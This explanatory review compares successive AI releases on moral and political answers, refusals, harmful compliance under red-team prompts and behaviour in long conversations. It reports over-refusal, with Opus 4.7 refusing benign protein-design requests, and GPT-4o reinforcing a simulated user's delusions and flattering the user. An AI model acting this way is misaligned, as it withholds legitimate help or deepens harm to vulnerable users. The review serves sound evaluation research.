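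For *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) created 1,079 dilemmas, each with six possible actions, one for each moral foundation. In one dilemma, the manager of a software company discovers a security flaw. The caring action is to warn users immediately, and the action that respects authority is to follow instructions from higher management. In one format, the model decided whether to take a single action. In another, it chose among all six. The table shows the percentage of the time that two generations of Claude took the action for each foundation.

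| Foundation | One action: Claude 3 | One action: Claude 3.5 | Six actions: Claude 3 | Six actions: Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 30 | 69 | 10 | 11 |
| Care | 65 | 88 | 26 | 28 |
| Fairness | 48 | 71 | 36 | 37 |
| Liberty | 37 | 71 | 19 | 15 |
| Loyalty | 16 | 37 | 3 | 3 |
| Sanctity | 37 | 70 | 7 | 6 |

With one action at a time, Claude 3.5 agreed more often than Claude 3 for every foundation, by 21 to 39 points. With six actions, no share changed by more than 4 points. The most likely explanation is that Claude 3.5 was more willing to accept whatever action the question proposed, while its priorities among the foundations stayed much the same.

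The results for liberty even point in opposite directions. Agreement with the liberty action almost doubled, but Claude 3.5 chose that action less often when it had alternatives. In a third format, which offered two actions at a time, it also chose liberty less often against each of the other five foundations, so a small real decline in liberty's priority is plausible. A study using only the first format would have reported a large increase.

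The GPT models changed in the other direction. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, agreement with single actions fell by 6 to 14 points for every foundation. When the models chose among all six, fairness rose from 27% to 33% and liberty from 11% to 18%. With more than a thousand dilemmas, sampling noise is unlikely to explain changes of this size. But the changes were not steady, since GPT-4, released between the two, chose fairness 39% of the time.

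A change in how often a model declines to choose can also distort the comparison. Claude 2 picked none of the six actions in 24% of the dilemmas, while Claude 3 nearly always picked one. Measured over all dilemmas, the share for care rose from 22% to 26%. But Claude 2's share was 29% of the dilemmas in which it made a choice, and measured from there, the rise becomes a fall. This second calculation assumes that Claude 2 would have chosen in the same proportions in the dilemmas it avoided. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know the share of missing answers to interpret them.

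GPT-4o also wrote the dilemmas and graded their quality, which could favor the GPT models in ways that are hard to detect. One author checked 10% of the dilemmas by hand, and GPT-4o's grades agreed with the human ones in over 92% of cases.

### Distance from human answers

Comparing models with people can show which way the models are moving. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models from six companies a survey that a representative sample of Americans had already taken. Respondents read 116 short scenes, such as a student copying a classmate's answers, and rate how wrong each one is from 0 to 4.

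On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. The largest gap was on loyalty. Almost every company's larger and more capable models were further from the human average than its smaller and older ones, giving more weight to care, fairness and liberty and less to loyalty and authority.

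Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for. If so, the falling weight on loyalty would be a side effect of making models more honest. The study did not test this, and Kirgis notes that it cannot show which stage of training causes the differences. The survey was also short, and the human answers came from a single sample.

A more capable model is not always a newer one. The four Claude models in the study include Claude 3 Opus, the largest of its generation, and the later but smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, so a trend across them mixes age with size. The main evidence for the trend is a chart that compresses the answers into two dimensions, which does not measure how much they changed from one release to the next.

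*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) follows model families over a longer period, including GPT models from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5 (2025). It uses a different set of human values, developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The GPT models' values became more tightly clustered over time, which the paper attributes to larger-scale pretraining. But GPT-2 was a text predictor that had not been trained to follow instructions, so its answers may have been scattered only because it could not take a questionnaire. In that case, part of the trend reflects better comprehension.

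### Political questions

Model size also affects answers to political questionnaires. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) tested several sizes of Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Aya on the political compass, a set of statements that places respondents on left–right and libertarian–authoritarian scales. In every family, the larger models gave more left-leaning and libertarian answers. A release that is larger than its predecessor may therefore give more left-leaning answers even if the developer changed nothing in its political training.

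One of the most detailed comparisons of successive commercial releases measures even-handedness, without placing models on a left–right scale. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses pairs of prompts from opposite political sides and scores whether the model gives both the same tone and the same amount of help. A higher percentage means more equal treatment. These are the results for some of the releases, rounded to whole percentages:

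| Release | Average | Tone | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65 | 43 | 87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 52 | 32 | 72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 43 | 35 | 51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 38 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 44 | 30 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48 | 34 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52 | 39 | 64 |
| Grok 4 | 51 | 27 | 74 |
| Grok 4.2 | 60 | 37 | 83 |
| Grok 4.3 | 48 | 25 | 72 |

OpenAI's average fell by about 22 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, then recovered about 14 by GPT-5.5. Most of the fall came from unequal help, which a study of tone alone would not have measured. Comparing only GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 would have shown a moderate decline, not the larger swing in between. Claude's score rose gradually across the three releases in the table, but the scores have no error ranges, so steps of about four points could be noise.

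These scores do not show which side a model favors. Two releases could have the same score even if one is more helpful to conservatives and the other to progressives.

Real conversations provide some evidence about the direction of change. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) had three AI judges classify answers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had given to users' political questions. Liberal answers exceeded conservative ones by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and by 2.1 for GPT-4. The paper suggests that the update made OpenAI's main product more neutral. That may be true, but the questions were not fixed, so the gap could also have narrowed because GPT-4's users asked about different subjects.

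### Order, wording and context

Even with identical questions, a model's political answers can change for reasons unrelated to its politics, such as a change in its sensitivity to the order of the options. Suppose a model has no preference between two answers but picks the first one 60% of the time, and its successor picks it 50% of the time. If the liberal answer always comes first, the share of liberal answers drops from 60% to 50%, and the new model seems more conservative. This risk is realistic, since Huang saw the effect of option order change even under a fixed model name. Randomizing the order, as Jotautaitė and colleagues did, prevents the error.

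Wording is harder to deal with because models differ in how sensitive they are to it. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asked several models about political disputes directly and then in four other ways. Rephrasing the question never changed GPT-4o's position, but for Grok-3-mini it was the most effective of the four methods. Across all the models, a short counterargument before the question changed 45 positions, and asking in another language changed 30. A release that is more sensitive to wording than its predecessor may give an unusual answer to one version of a question. Asking each question in several paraphrases would show whether the new position holds across wordings.

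Earlier parts of a conversation can also affect a model's answers. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), simulated users revealed their views on abortion and later asked about gun control. Only Grok's answers on guns mirrored the user's side on abortion. If a questionnaire puts all its items into one conversation, a later answer may reflect what the model has inferred about the user. Kirgis avoided this by sending every question separately.

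### How quickly findings go out of date

A careful result about one release may not apply for long. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes a study, published on November 2, 2026, in which Owen Queen and James Zou (a coauthor of the 2023 ChatGPT paper) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. Most of the findings no longer held or had become much weaker within 15 months of their publication. For example, models used to invent references often, but the rate for the best current models is at or near zero.

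Turner gives an example of how slow publication adds to the problem. An article from April 2026 reported that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain exam questions, but all of its AI answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

Queen and Zou tracked findings by release date across models from different developers, so their result does not give the rate of change within one family. A bias could disappear from one company's models and persist in another's. Many of the best-known findings also concern obvious mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a word, which every developer wants to fix. Moral and political leanings may last longer, since developers do not agree on which answers are correct.

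Checking an old finding about values requires either the old model or its saved answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* ran the same scripted conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026 and with Grok 4.3 in July, and had one AI judge grade both sets. Grok 3 was no longer available by then, so the comparison was possible only because the February conversations had been saved. If only the scores had been saved, the old answers could not have been graded again. Fan and colleagues have since changed their software to store the answer to every question, which will allow paired comparisons in future audits.

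## Refusals and harmful answers in successive releases

When a new release refuses more requests than the old one, it may have become better at recognizing dangerous requests, or it may have become more likely to refuse requests of any kind. A falling refusal rate is also ambiguous, since the model may have stopped over-refusing (refusing legitimate requests) or started helping with harmful ones.

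Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested how often 21 openly downloadable models refused harmless prompts (over-refusal) and gave unsafe answers to harmful ones (harmful compliance). The correlation between the two rates was close to zero (−0.03). Airavata, an Indian model, refused 41% of the harmless prompts on one benchmark and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of the harmful ones. Both rates were below 1% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

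Youden's J, a measure from medical testing, takes both sides into account:

> J = share of high-risk prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

A model that refuses every high-risk prompt and no benign ones scores 1. A model that refuses both equally often scores 0, however cautious it is. Suppose two models each receive 100 high-risk and 100 benign prompts:

> Model A refuses 90 high-risk and 10 benign prompts: J = 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80
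>
> Model B refuses 100 high-risk and 80 benign prompts: J = 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20

Model B refuses 180 of the 200 prompts, and Model A refuses 100. B makes 10 more correct refusals than A and 70 more mistaken ones, so its refusal rate alone overstates how much safer it is.

### Biology requests to three versions of Claude Opus

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used J to compare 19 models in May 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. Its 141 prompts form 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set describe the same protein-design task, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a target, but name different targets. The benign prompt names an ordinary human protein. The borderline prompt names a protein from a dangerous pathogen, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. The dual-use prompt, so called because the research could serve good or harmful ends, names a toxin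 or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. Every model answered each prompt five times, at a temperature of 0.7 and with the same short system prompt. Three AI judges from other companies classified Claude's answers by majority vote.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts refused | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline prompts refused | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
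| Dual-use prompts refused | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All prompts refused | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.9% |
| Youden's J | 0.671 | 0.667 | 0.234 |

Versions 4.5 and 4.6 were statistically indistinguishable. A prompt counted as refused if the model refused it in at least three of its five trials. By this measure, 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had answered and answered none that 4.6 had refused. Twenty-one of these prompts were benign and two were borderline. J fell by 65%, entirely because of the benign prompts.

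To test whether the three versions differed at all, Weidener and colleagues used Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test from two versions to three or more. They matched the versions' answers by prompt and trial number, which gave 703 complete sets of three answers. Sets in which all three versions refused, or all three answered, carry no information about differences and drop out. The published counts imply that 116 sets remained. If the versions were equally prone to refuse, their refusals in those sets would be about equally numerous. Instead, 4.7 refused 111 more times than either of the others, which puts it 74 above the average of the three and the others 37 below. With three versions, the formula is:

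> Q = 3 × (sum of squared distances from the average) ÷ (sets without agreement)
>
> Q = 3 × (37² + 37² + 74²) ÷ 116 ≈ 212.4

If the versions did not differ, Q would exceed 6 only about 5% of the time. A large Q indicates that at least one version differs but not which one, so Weidener and colleagues then ran McNemar's test on each pair. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 disagreed in only six trials, three in each direction. Versions 4.6 and 4.7 disagreed in 113, and in 112 of those only 4.7 refused.

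Five answers to the same prompt are not independent, so Q overstates the evidence. But the conclusion still holds if each prompt counts only once. If both directions were equally likely, the chance of all 23 changes going the same way would be about one in four million.

Weidener and colleagues describe the change as a loss of calibration, not a gain in safety. The loss is clear, at least for these biology requests. It is harder to tell whether safety also improved, because Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt, and all three versions always refused a separate set of 15 plainly harmful prompts. Later versions could not have scored higher on either set, so the benchmark would not have detected any improvement in 4.7's ability to spot disguised harmful requests. The dual-use prompts also describe legitimate research, and some biologists would consider refusing them a mistake too.

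The choice of high-risk prompts can change J a great deal. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.13 with the dual-use prompts and 0.92 with the 15 plainly harmful ones, although each Claude version scores the same with both. J also does not account for partial answers. Gemini gave hedged, incomplete help on 64% of the dual-use prompts. A release that gave this kind of help where the previous one refused would get a lower J, even if the help was useless to an attacker.

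### Did the model change, or the filter?

A refusal can come from the model or from a content filter. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute Claude's high refusal rates to Anthropic's access path (the model and its serving stack together), and not necessarily to the weights. One reason is that 2,218 of the 2,223 Claude refusals (99.8%) carry the same reason code, for safety policy. They think this suggests a few standard refusal messages, since case-by-case decisions by the model would probably produce more varied reasons.

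This figure may partly result from the study's labeling rule, which automatically gave the safety-policy code to replies that came back as filtered content, without sending them to the judges. The filtered replies are better evidence than the figure. All of the Claude models' refusals of the 15 plainly harmful prompts came back as filtered content. Most of their refusals also did in a follow-up test, which gave five models 36 of the main prompts under four other system prompts.

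In that follow-up, Opus 4.7 refused between 94% and 100% of the prompts whatever the system prompt said. The refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro rose from 0% to 87% when the system prompt told it to refuse if in doubt. A filter that the system prompt barely affects would explain Claude's stability, but the stability is weaker evidence for such a filter than it looks, because a model that already refuses nearly everything can't refuse much more.

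The close match between 4.5 and 4.6 also suggests a filter. Two different models, sampled with some randomness, would normally disagree on more than six of 703 answers. A filter that blocked the same prompts for both would explain the agreement, and a stricter filter could then explain the jump in refusals at 4.7. This is a guess, because Weidener and colleagues do not report how many of the 23 newly refused prompts the filter blocked.

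Anthropic's statements about Opus 4.7 are consistent with this explanation but do not confirm it. Anthropic launched the model with new safeguards that automatically block high-risk cybersecurity requests, so filters and weights changed at the same time, although these safeguards would not explain refusals to design proteins. In its own tests, Anthropic found that 4.7's safety profile was similar to 4.6's. The newer model was slightly more likely to give too much detail in harm-reduction advice about drugs, which suggests that it had not become more cautious about everything. The weights may still have contributed, since Anthropic's study of expressed values found a shift toward caution in 4.7.

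Anthropic had also changed its biology filters in an earlier release, Sonnet 4.5. Its page *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes new filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the page, the filters sometimes block legitimate requests, and even the strings of characters programmers use to identify versions of their code can trigger them. Anthropic suggests sending blocked requests to the older Sonnet 4, which "uses different safety measures". Anyone who compared Sonnet 4 and 4.5 on biology would therefore have compared two sets of filters as well as two models.

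Recording how each refusal arrives could help researchers identify its cause. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes three forms of refusal in its API, the interface through which other programs use the models. If a filter stops the answer, the API returns the stop reason "refusal" and the policy category involved. If the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. A request that fails an initial check produces an error code. A filter's refusal is not an error, so a program that looks only for errors will miss it. If nearly all of 4.7's additional refusals carried the filter's stop reason, the filter would be the likely cause, and if they were ordinary text, the cause would be the model.

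The stop reason does not always show whether the model or the filter changed. Anthropic's filters check the model's answers as well as the user's requests, so a new model that writes in more detail could set off an unchanged filter more often. When a filter blocks a request, nobody learns what the model would have answered. The cleanest test would be to give both versions the same prompts, once with the filters on and once with them off. Anthropic could run this test, and some of the vetted researchers to whom it offers exemptions might be able to as well.

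In a similar comparison of cybersecurity skills, Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat more capable than 4.7 on most tests without safeguards. With safeguards, the two performed about equally, so testing only with safeguards would have missed the change in the model.

Claude's over-refusal in biology may be temporary. In Anthropic's tests, the later Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, but that rate is an average over all benign requests, and the rate on protein design could still be higher. In the same tests, safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, so a refusal rate measured through the API may not apply to the app.

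### Two generations of models that accept images

Another way to compare releases is to have people rate how harmful the answers are. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, February 2026) does this for an older and a newer model from each of four families of multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Every model received the same 726 hostile prompts, which 26 professional testers had written to elicit help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behavior. Half the prompts were text only, and the other half combined text with an image. Annotators who did not know which model had produced an answer gave 82,256 harm ratings on a scale from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful).

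The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced something harmful. Ford and colleagues report that it rose by 8% from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and by 10% from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5. It fell by 7% for Mistral's Pixtral models and by 5% for Alibaba's Qwen models.

The GPT figure does not match the rates in the paper's results section, where GPT-4o's rate is 6.7% for prompts with images and 4.3% for text alone, and GPT-5's rates are 27.4% and 26.2%. By those figures, the rate rose about fivefold, or by 21 percentage points. But the appendix lists GPT-4o at 9% with images, 30% with text alone and 19% overall. An increase from 19% to GPT-5's 27% is 8 percentage points, or roughly 40% in relative terms.

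The appendix is almost certainly right. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), which first reported on the four older models, also gives 19% for GPT-4o, and the raw counts of ratings give the same figure. The lower figures also contradict the paper's own statement that GPT-4o was more vulnerable to text-only prompts. The discrepancy for Claude Sonnet 3.5 is smaller: the appendix gives 9%, but the earlier paper and the raw counts both give about 11%, which would reduce Claude's rise from 10 points to 8.5.

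In the raw counts, the overall success rate is also close to the share of individual ratings above 1, so a "mildly harmful" rating counts as much as an "extremely harmful" one. The table separates the two levels of harm and adds the share of ratings in which the annotator marked the answer as a default refusal, meaning the model declined to engage at all. All figures are percentages of each model's ratings, calculated from the raw counts.

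| Model | Any harm | Mild harm | Moderate harm or worse | Default refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 4.0 | 15.2 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | 13.9 | 12.7 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 10.7 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 12.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.1 | 11.0 | 8.2 | 1.4 |
| Pixtral 12B | 62.4 | 9.0 | 53.4 | 2.1 |
| Pixtral Large | 54.9 | 11.5 | 43.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 38.6 | 7.8 | 30.9 | 31.1 |
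| Qwen Omni | 33.9 | 7.0 | 26.9 | 40.0 |

The increase for GPT-5 consists entirely of mild harm. Ratings of moderate harm or worse fell from 15% to 13%, and "extremely harmful" ratings fell from 5% to 1%. Whether GPT-5 is less safe than GPT-4o on these prompts depends on how much weight mild harm deserves. Claude's ratings worsened at both levels.

Most of GPT-4o's ratings were for default refusals, and GPT-5 produced hardly any. Default refusals are harmless by definition, while annotators can object to even a careful answer to a hostile prompt. Such a large change in style was probably deliberate. Ford and colleagues attribute Claude's low harm scores to the fact that it had the highest refusal rate in both generations. But in their counts, GPT-4o refused most often among the older models and Qwen Omni among the newer ones, so either the explanation or the counts must be wrong.

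### Did the annotators change the result?

Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones. The refusal analysis lists 29 participants, so apparently nobody rated both generations. If the second group was stricter overall, every new model would look worse than it was. That cannot explain the whole pattern, though, because Pixtral and Qwen improved.

The groups of annotators may also have drawn the line between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful" in different places, so some of the apparent rise in the GPT and Claude families may be a measurement artifact. Annotators disagreed most often over this line. If the second group drew it lower, the effect would be largest for models that engage with hostile prompts but seldom say anything clearly dangerous, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It would be smaller for Qwen Omni, which often refuses outright.

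The statistical analysis accounts for differences in annotators' severity. But no annotator rated both generations, so the analysis cannot fully separate the effect of a stricter group from that of more harmful models. Ford and colleagues kept the old answers, so they could still check this by asking the second group to rate a sample.

The number of ratings per answer also fell, from about 16 to 12, but this matters less. The overall rate is in effect a share of all ratings, so having fewer makes it less precise without biasing it up or down. If one harmful rating were enough to count an attack as successful, the older models would look worse just because their answers received more ratings.

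The drop in GPT's default refusals is too large to attribute to the annotators, since the second group applied the default refusal label to 40% of Qwen Omni's ratings. The cause could still lie outside the model weights, because Ford and colleagues accessed all eight models through their developers' APIs and could not see what filters were in place. The models in each pair also differ in more than age. For example, Pixtral Large is larger than Pixtral 12B.

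### Stable families, changing releases

Ford and colleagues conclude that safety is not stable across updates. Al Hasan and Biswas instead stress stability, finding that refusal and harmful compliance vary less within model families than between them. They ran downloaded models directly, so developers' filters could not affect the results. In their main example, over-refusal on the ToxiGen benchmark rose only from 6.62% in Llama 2 to 8.61% in Llama 3.1.

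That comparison leaves out the release in between. The appendix gives over-refusal rates for all three, in versions with 7 or 8 billion weights:

| Benchmark | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 6.62% | 17.08% | 8.61% |
| OR-Bench | 10.38% | 11.12% | 3.67% |
| XSTest | 9.78% | 4.22% | 3.78% |
| BOLD | 8.87% | 2.80% | 0.53% |

On ToxiGen, over-refusal more than doubled and then halved. The margins of error on ToxiGen are about 0.2 points, so sampling noise cannot explain the spike. On the other three benchmarks, over-refusal ended far below where it started, and it almost disappeared on BOLD, which uses mostly harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia.

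The statistical evidence for stable families is weak too. The test covers only two families, Llama and Qwen, with three generations each, and its result for over-refusal (p = 0.07) misses the usual threshold for significance. Al Hasan and Biswas cite a variance in over-refusal of only 0.12 among the Qwen generations, but they don't give the corresponding figure for Llama, which is about 31 by the same calculation.

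Harmful compliance on ToxiGen stayed below 0.12% in all three Llama generations, according to the main AI judge. A second judge put the rate for Llama 3.1 at 1.12%, about ten times the main judge's 0.11%, although the two agreed closely on over-refusal. One author reviewed 50 answers on which the judges had disagreed, and reportedly agreed with the first judge on 47 and the second on 41. These counts can't both be right, because the judges labeled each answer differently and the two counts should total no more than 50. Small changes in harmful compliance between Llama releases are therefore impossible to interpret.

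Model families can differ consistently even when their individual releases change a great deal. On ToxiGen, every Llama generation tested refused a larger share of harmless prompts than any of the three Qwen generations, whose rates ran from 2.7% to 3.3%. But Llama's rate changed by 10.5 points between Llama 2 and Llama 3, more than the 7.7-point gap between the two families' averages. In the multimodal study, the four families ranked in the same order in both generations, with Claude giving harmful answers least often and Pixtral most often, even though Claude's rate nearly doubled.

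A model family's record is of some use to a company choosing between developers, but a team planning an upgrade needs to run its own prompts through both versions. A laboratory using Opus 4.6 could have known that Claude models refuse many biology requests without knowing about the 23 prompts that 4.7 would refuse.

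## Values and character in conversations

People more often ask a chatbot whether to take a new job, how to handle a quarrel with a friend or what is wrong with a business plan than which moral foundation it prefers. The answer can be encouraging or severe, brief or full of warnings. A questionnaire can miss such differences because its writers have to guess in advance which ones matter. It also usually stops after one answer, while some behavior appears only after ten or fifteen exchanges.

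The drawback of real conversations is that users choose which model to talk to and bring different problems to each. Suppose two releases both warn about risks in 40% of medical conversations and 10% of all others. If medical conversations make up 20% of the old release's total and 50% of the new one's, the overall share with a warning rises from 16% to 25%, even though the models behave identically.

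Researchers can remove this effect by comparing medical conversations only with other medical conversations, but that works only for differences they have recorded. People who switch to the newest model may also be more experienced or ask harder questions, and a topic label does not record either difference. Researchers can also simulate the user with a language model, so that every version talks to the same user, although that user is not a real person.

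### From 3,307 values to four axes

Anthropic used real conversations for its July 2026 study of expressed values. In an earlier project, *Values in the Wild*, the company had analyzed 700,000 anonymized conversations and found 3,307 different values in Claude's responses. Nobody can interpret thousands of separate changes, so the new study reduced them in several steps:

1. Researchers grouped values with similar meanings by hand, which left 339.
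2. They sampled 309,815 conversations from Claude.ai in which the user had set a subjective task. Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 contributed equally, and so did the site's 20 most common languages. That gave about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language.
3. Claude marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in each conversation. It also labeled the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed.
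4. A statistical technique called dimensionality reduction found which values tend to appear together. Responses that Claude labeled warm, for example, often also counted as encouraging and positive, and less often as rigorous or accurate. These two groups became the ends of one axis.
5. The researchers controlled for task, topic and the user's values, then averaged each model's positions on the axes.

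The result was four axes. The first runs from deference, which includes accommodating the user's preferences, to caution, which includes reducing harm. The second runs from warmth to rigor, and the third from depth to brevity. The fourth runs from candor about uncertainty to execution, meaning a polished, confident result. The table shows the models' positions on the two axes where Opus moved most, in standard deviations from the average of all conversations.

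| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | 0.14 toward deference | 0.09 toward deference | 0.24 toward caution |
| Depth or brevity | 0.14 toward brevity | 0.08 toward brevity | 0.23 toward depth |

Zero on these axes is the average of the three models in the sample, not a neutral or ideal position. Opus 4.6 was deferential compared with this group, and might have looked cautious in a sample of three older models. The distance between two releases does not depend on where zero lies.

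### How far Opus moved

Opus 4.6 and 4.7 lie on opposite sides of zero on both axes, so the size of each shift is the sum of the two distances:

> toward caution: 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33 standard deviations
>
> toward depth: 0.08 + 0.23 = 0.31 standard deviations

By comparison, the typical spread between conversations is one standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with 4.6 about 59% of the time, rather than the 50% expected if the models were identical. The differences among all three models account for only about 3% of the variation on this axis, so a user could not tell from one conversation which release had answered.

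The shift is still far too large to be sampling noise. Each model contributed about 103,000 conversations, so the standard error of a difference is about 0.004 if the conversations are independent. A small shift in the average can also have a larger effect at the extremes. On the same bell curve, the share of conversations more than two standard deviations toward caution would rise from 1.8% to 3.9%, which someone who talks to Claude every day might well notice.

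Claude also wrote short descriptions of how each value appeared. In these, Opus 4.7 more often flagged risks unprompted, challenged false assumptions and criticized the user's work candidly, while Opus 4.6 answered directly and did only what the user had asked. Users had already remarked that 4.7 hedges more than other models, and Anthropic takes the agreement between these remarks and its results as a sign that the method detects real differences between models. RefusalBench also found 4.7 more restrictive, although a filter may explain its biology refusals.

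The two shifts may partly reflect a single change. Accommodation and respect for the user's preferences are among the strongest values at the deference end of one axis and the brevity end of another. If Opus 4.7 expressed these two values less often, it would move toward both caution and depth. Answer length could also contribute, because a longer answer gives the labeler more places to find a warning or a nuance.

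Judging by the published positions, Opus 4.6 seems to lean furthest toward rigor, although Anthropic writes that Opus 4.7 does. Sonnet 4.6 was 0.17 toward warmth and Opus 4.6 was 0.10 toward rigor. If the three positions average about zero, as they do on the other two axes, Opus 4.7 would be about 0.07 toward rigor. So there is little reason to think rigor increased from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7.

Differences between languages cannot explain the shifts, because the sample gave every language equal weight for each model. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian, so two people who ask about the same business plan in Hindi and Russian may form different impressions of it. But languages differed least on the two axes where Opus moved most. Because of the equal weights, the averages don't describe Claude's typical conversation, and they could hide the fact that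 a release changed in only some languages.

### What the axes leave out

The four axes capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values, though any four axes would capture about 1.2% (4 ÷ 339) if all 339 values varied independently and counted equally. Some of the remaining 85% is probably labeling noise, but two releases could have the same position on every axis and still differ in a value that none of the axes weights heavily. The method also picks out the values that best distinguish conversations, which may not be the ones that best distinguish releases. A team worried about one value, such as honesty about mistakes, should check that value directly.

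Claude labeled the conversations, which is a concern because the judge and the three models belong to the same family. If Claude tends to miss flattery in Claude's answers, the labels will undercount it for all three models and may not show an increase. Human readers or another company's model could label a sample of the conversations to test this.

Controlling for the user's values can bias the comparison between releases, because users react to what the model writes. A user who gets an unwanted warning may reply impatiently, and the labeler may record a preference for efficiency. If the analysis then compares only conversations with similarly impatient users, it removes part of the difference that the release caused, and the measured shift would be smaller than the real one. Unrecorded differences between users could bias the result in either direction.

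The conversations also took place on Claude.ai, so the positions reflect each model together with that site's system prompt and the rest of its serving stack. Anthropic lists changing the system prompt as one possible way to steer expressed values.

Anthropic writes that the differences in values between Claude models are likely results of character training, among other factors. It also writes that Claude's values "vary in ways we didn't deliberately choose", a remark that covers differences between languages as well as between models. The two statements are compatible, since a developer can choose a training method deliberately without foreseeing all its effects. Anthropic proposes to adjust the character training or the system prompt and check whether the value profile changes as expected. Such an experiment could link a shift to a cause, which a comparison of finished releases can't do.

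### Long conversations with a simulated user

Kirgis and colleagues avoided the problem of self-selected users by simulating a user. They instructed the open model Kimi K2 to play a trusting "seeker" who can be led into delusional thinking but does not start it. In one of the 14 opening messages, the user has slept two hours and reports that elevators stop at whatever floor comes to mind. Others are about vaccine contracts, UFOs or control of the weather.

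Each opening was used for four 20-turn conversations, one with GPT-4o and one with GPT-5 through both the API and the ChatGPT interface, making 56 conversations in all. The API conversations ran automatically. Research assistants copied the other messages into ChatGPT by hand, using temporary chats so that earlier conversations would not affect later ones. Two research assistants and a dated GPT-5 snapshot graded each answer for four harmful and four helpful behaviors, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the total strength per turn, averaged over the two human graders.

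| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, chat | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviors | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy (flattery) | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All helpful behaviors | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referral to outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o through both the API and the chat interface, but the improvement was much larger through the API. There, harmful behavior fell by 10.8 points per turn and helpful behavior rose about seventeenfold. In the chat interface, harmful behavior fell by 5.1 points, still a clear improvement, but helpful behavior rose by only 0.8 points, less than the standard error of the difference. A study that used only the API would have reported a large increase in helpful behavior that people using ChatGPT may hardly have seen.

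The averages also don't show how behavior changed within conversations. In the chat interface, the two models referred the user to outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's rose to a peak near the end, when the user was deeper in the delusion. The models were close on delusion reinforcement and escalation for the first few turns and diverged sharply in the second half, so a test that stopped after one or two answers would have found little difference between them.

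GPT-5 was still far from ideal. Kirgis and colleagues write that it averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn. This slightly overstates the rate, because the score of 0.78 counts stronger instances up to three times, so there were at most 0.78 instances per turn. A strange conversation could also receive a good score. In one, the simulated user kept typing while claiming to be riding in an ambulance and then to have reached the hospital, and GPT-5 continued to respond positively.

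Some of the grades are more reliable than others. The two assistants' grades had a correlation of 0.68 for referrals to help but only 0.09 for harmful advice, so the apparent fall in harmful advice means little by itself. Each assistant agreed more with GPT-5's grades than with the other assistant's. GPT-5 was grading its own model family, which could have been a problem, but the main results were the same with any of the three graders.

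### The same name on a different route or date

According to OpenAI's documentation, the two API names in the audit were meant to let outsiders evaluate the models used in ChatGPT. Yet GPT-4o's harmful behavior was over 70% higher through the API than in the chat interface. For GPT-5, the difference was well within the margin of error.

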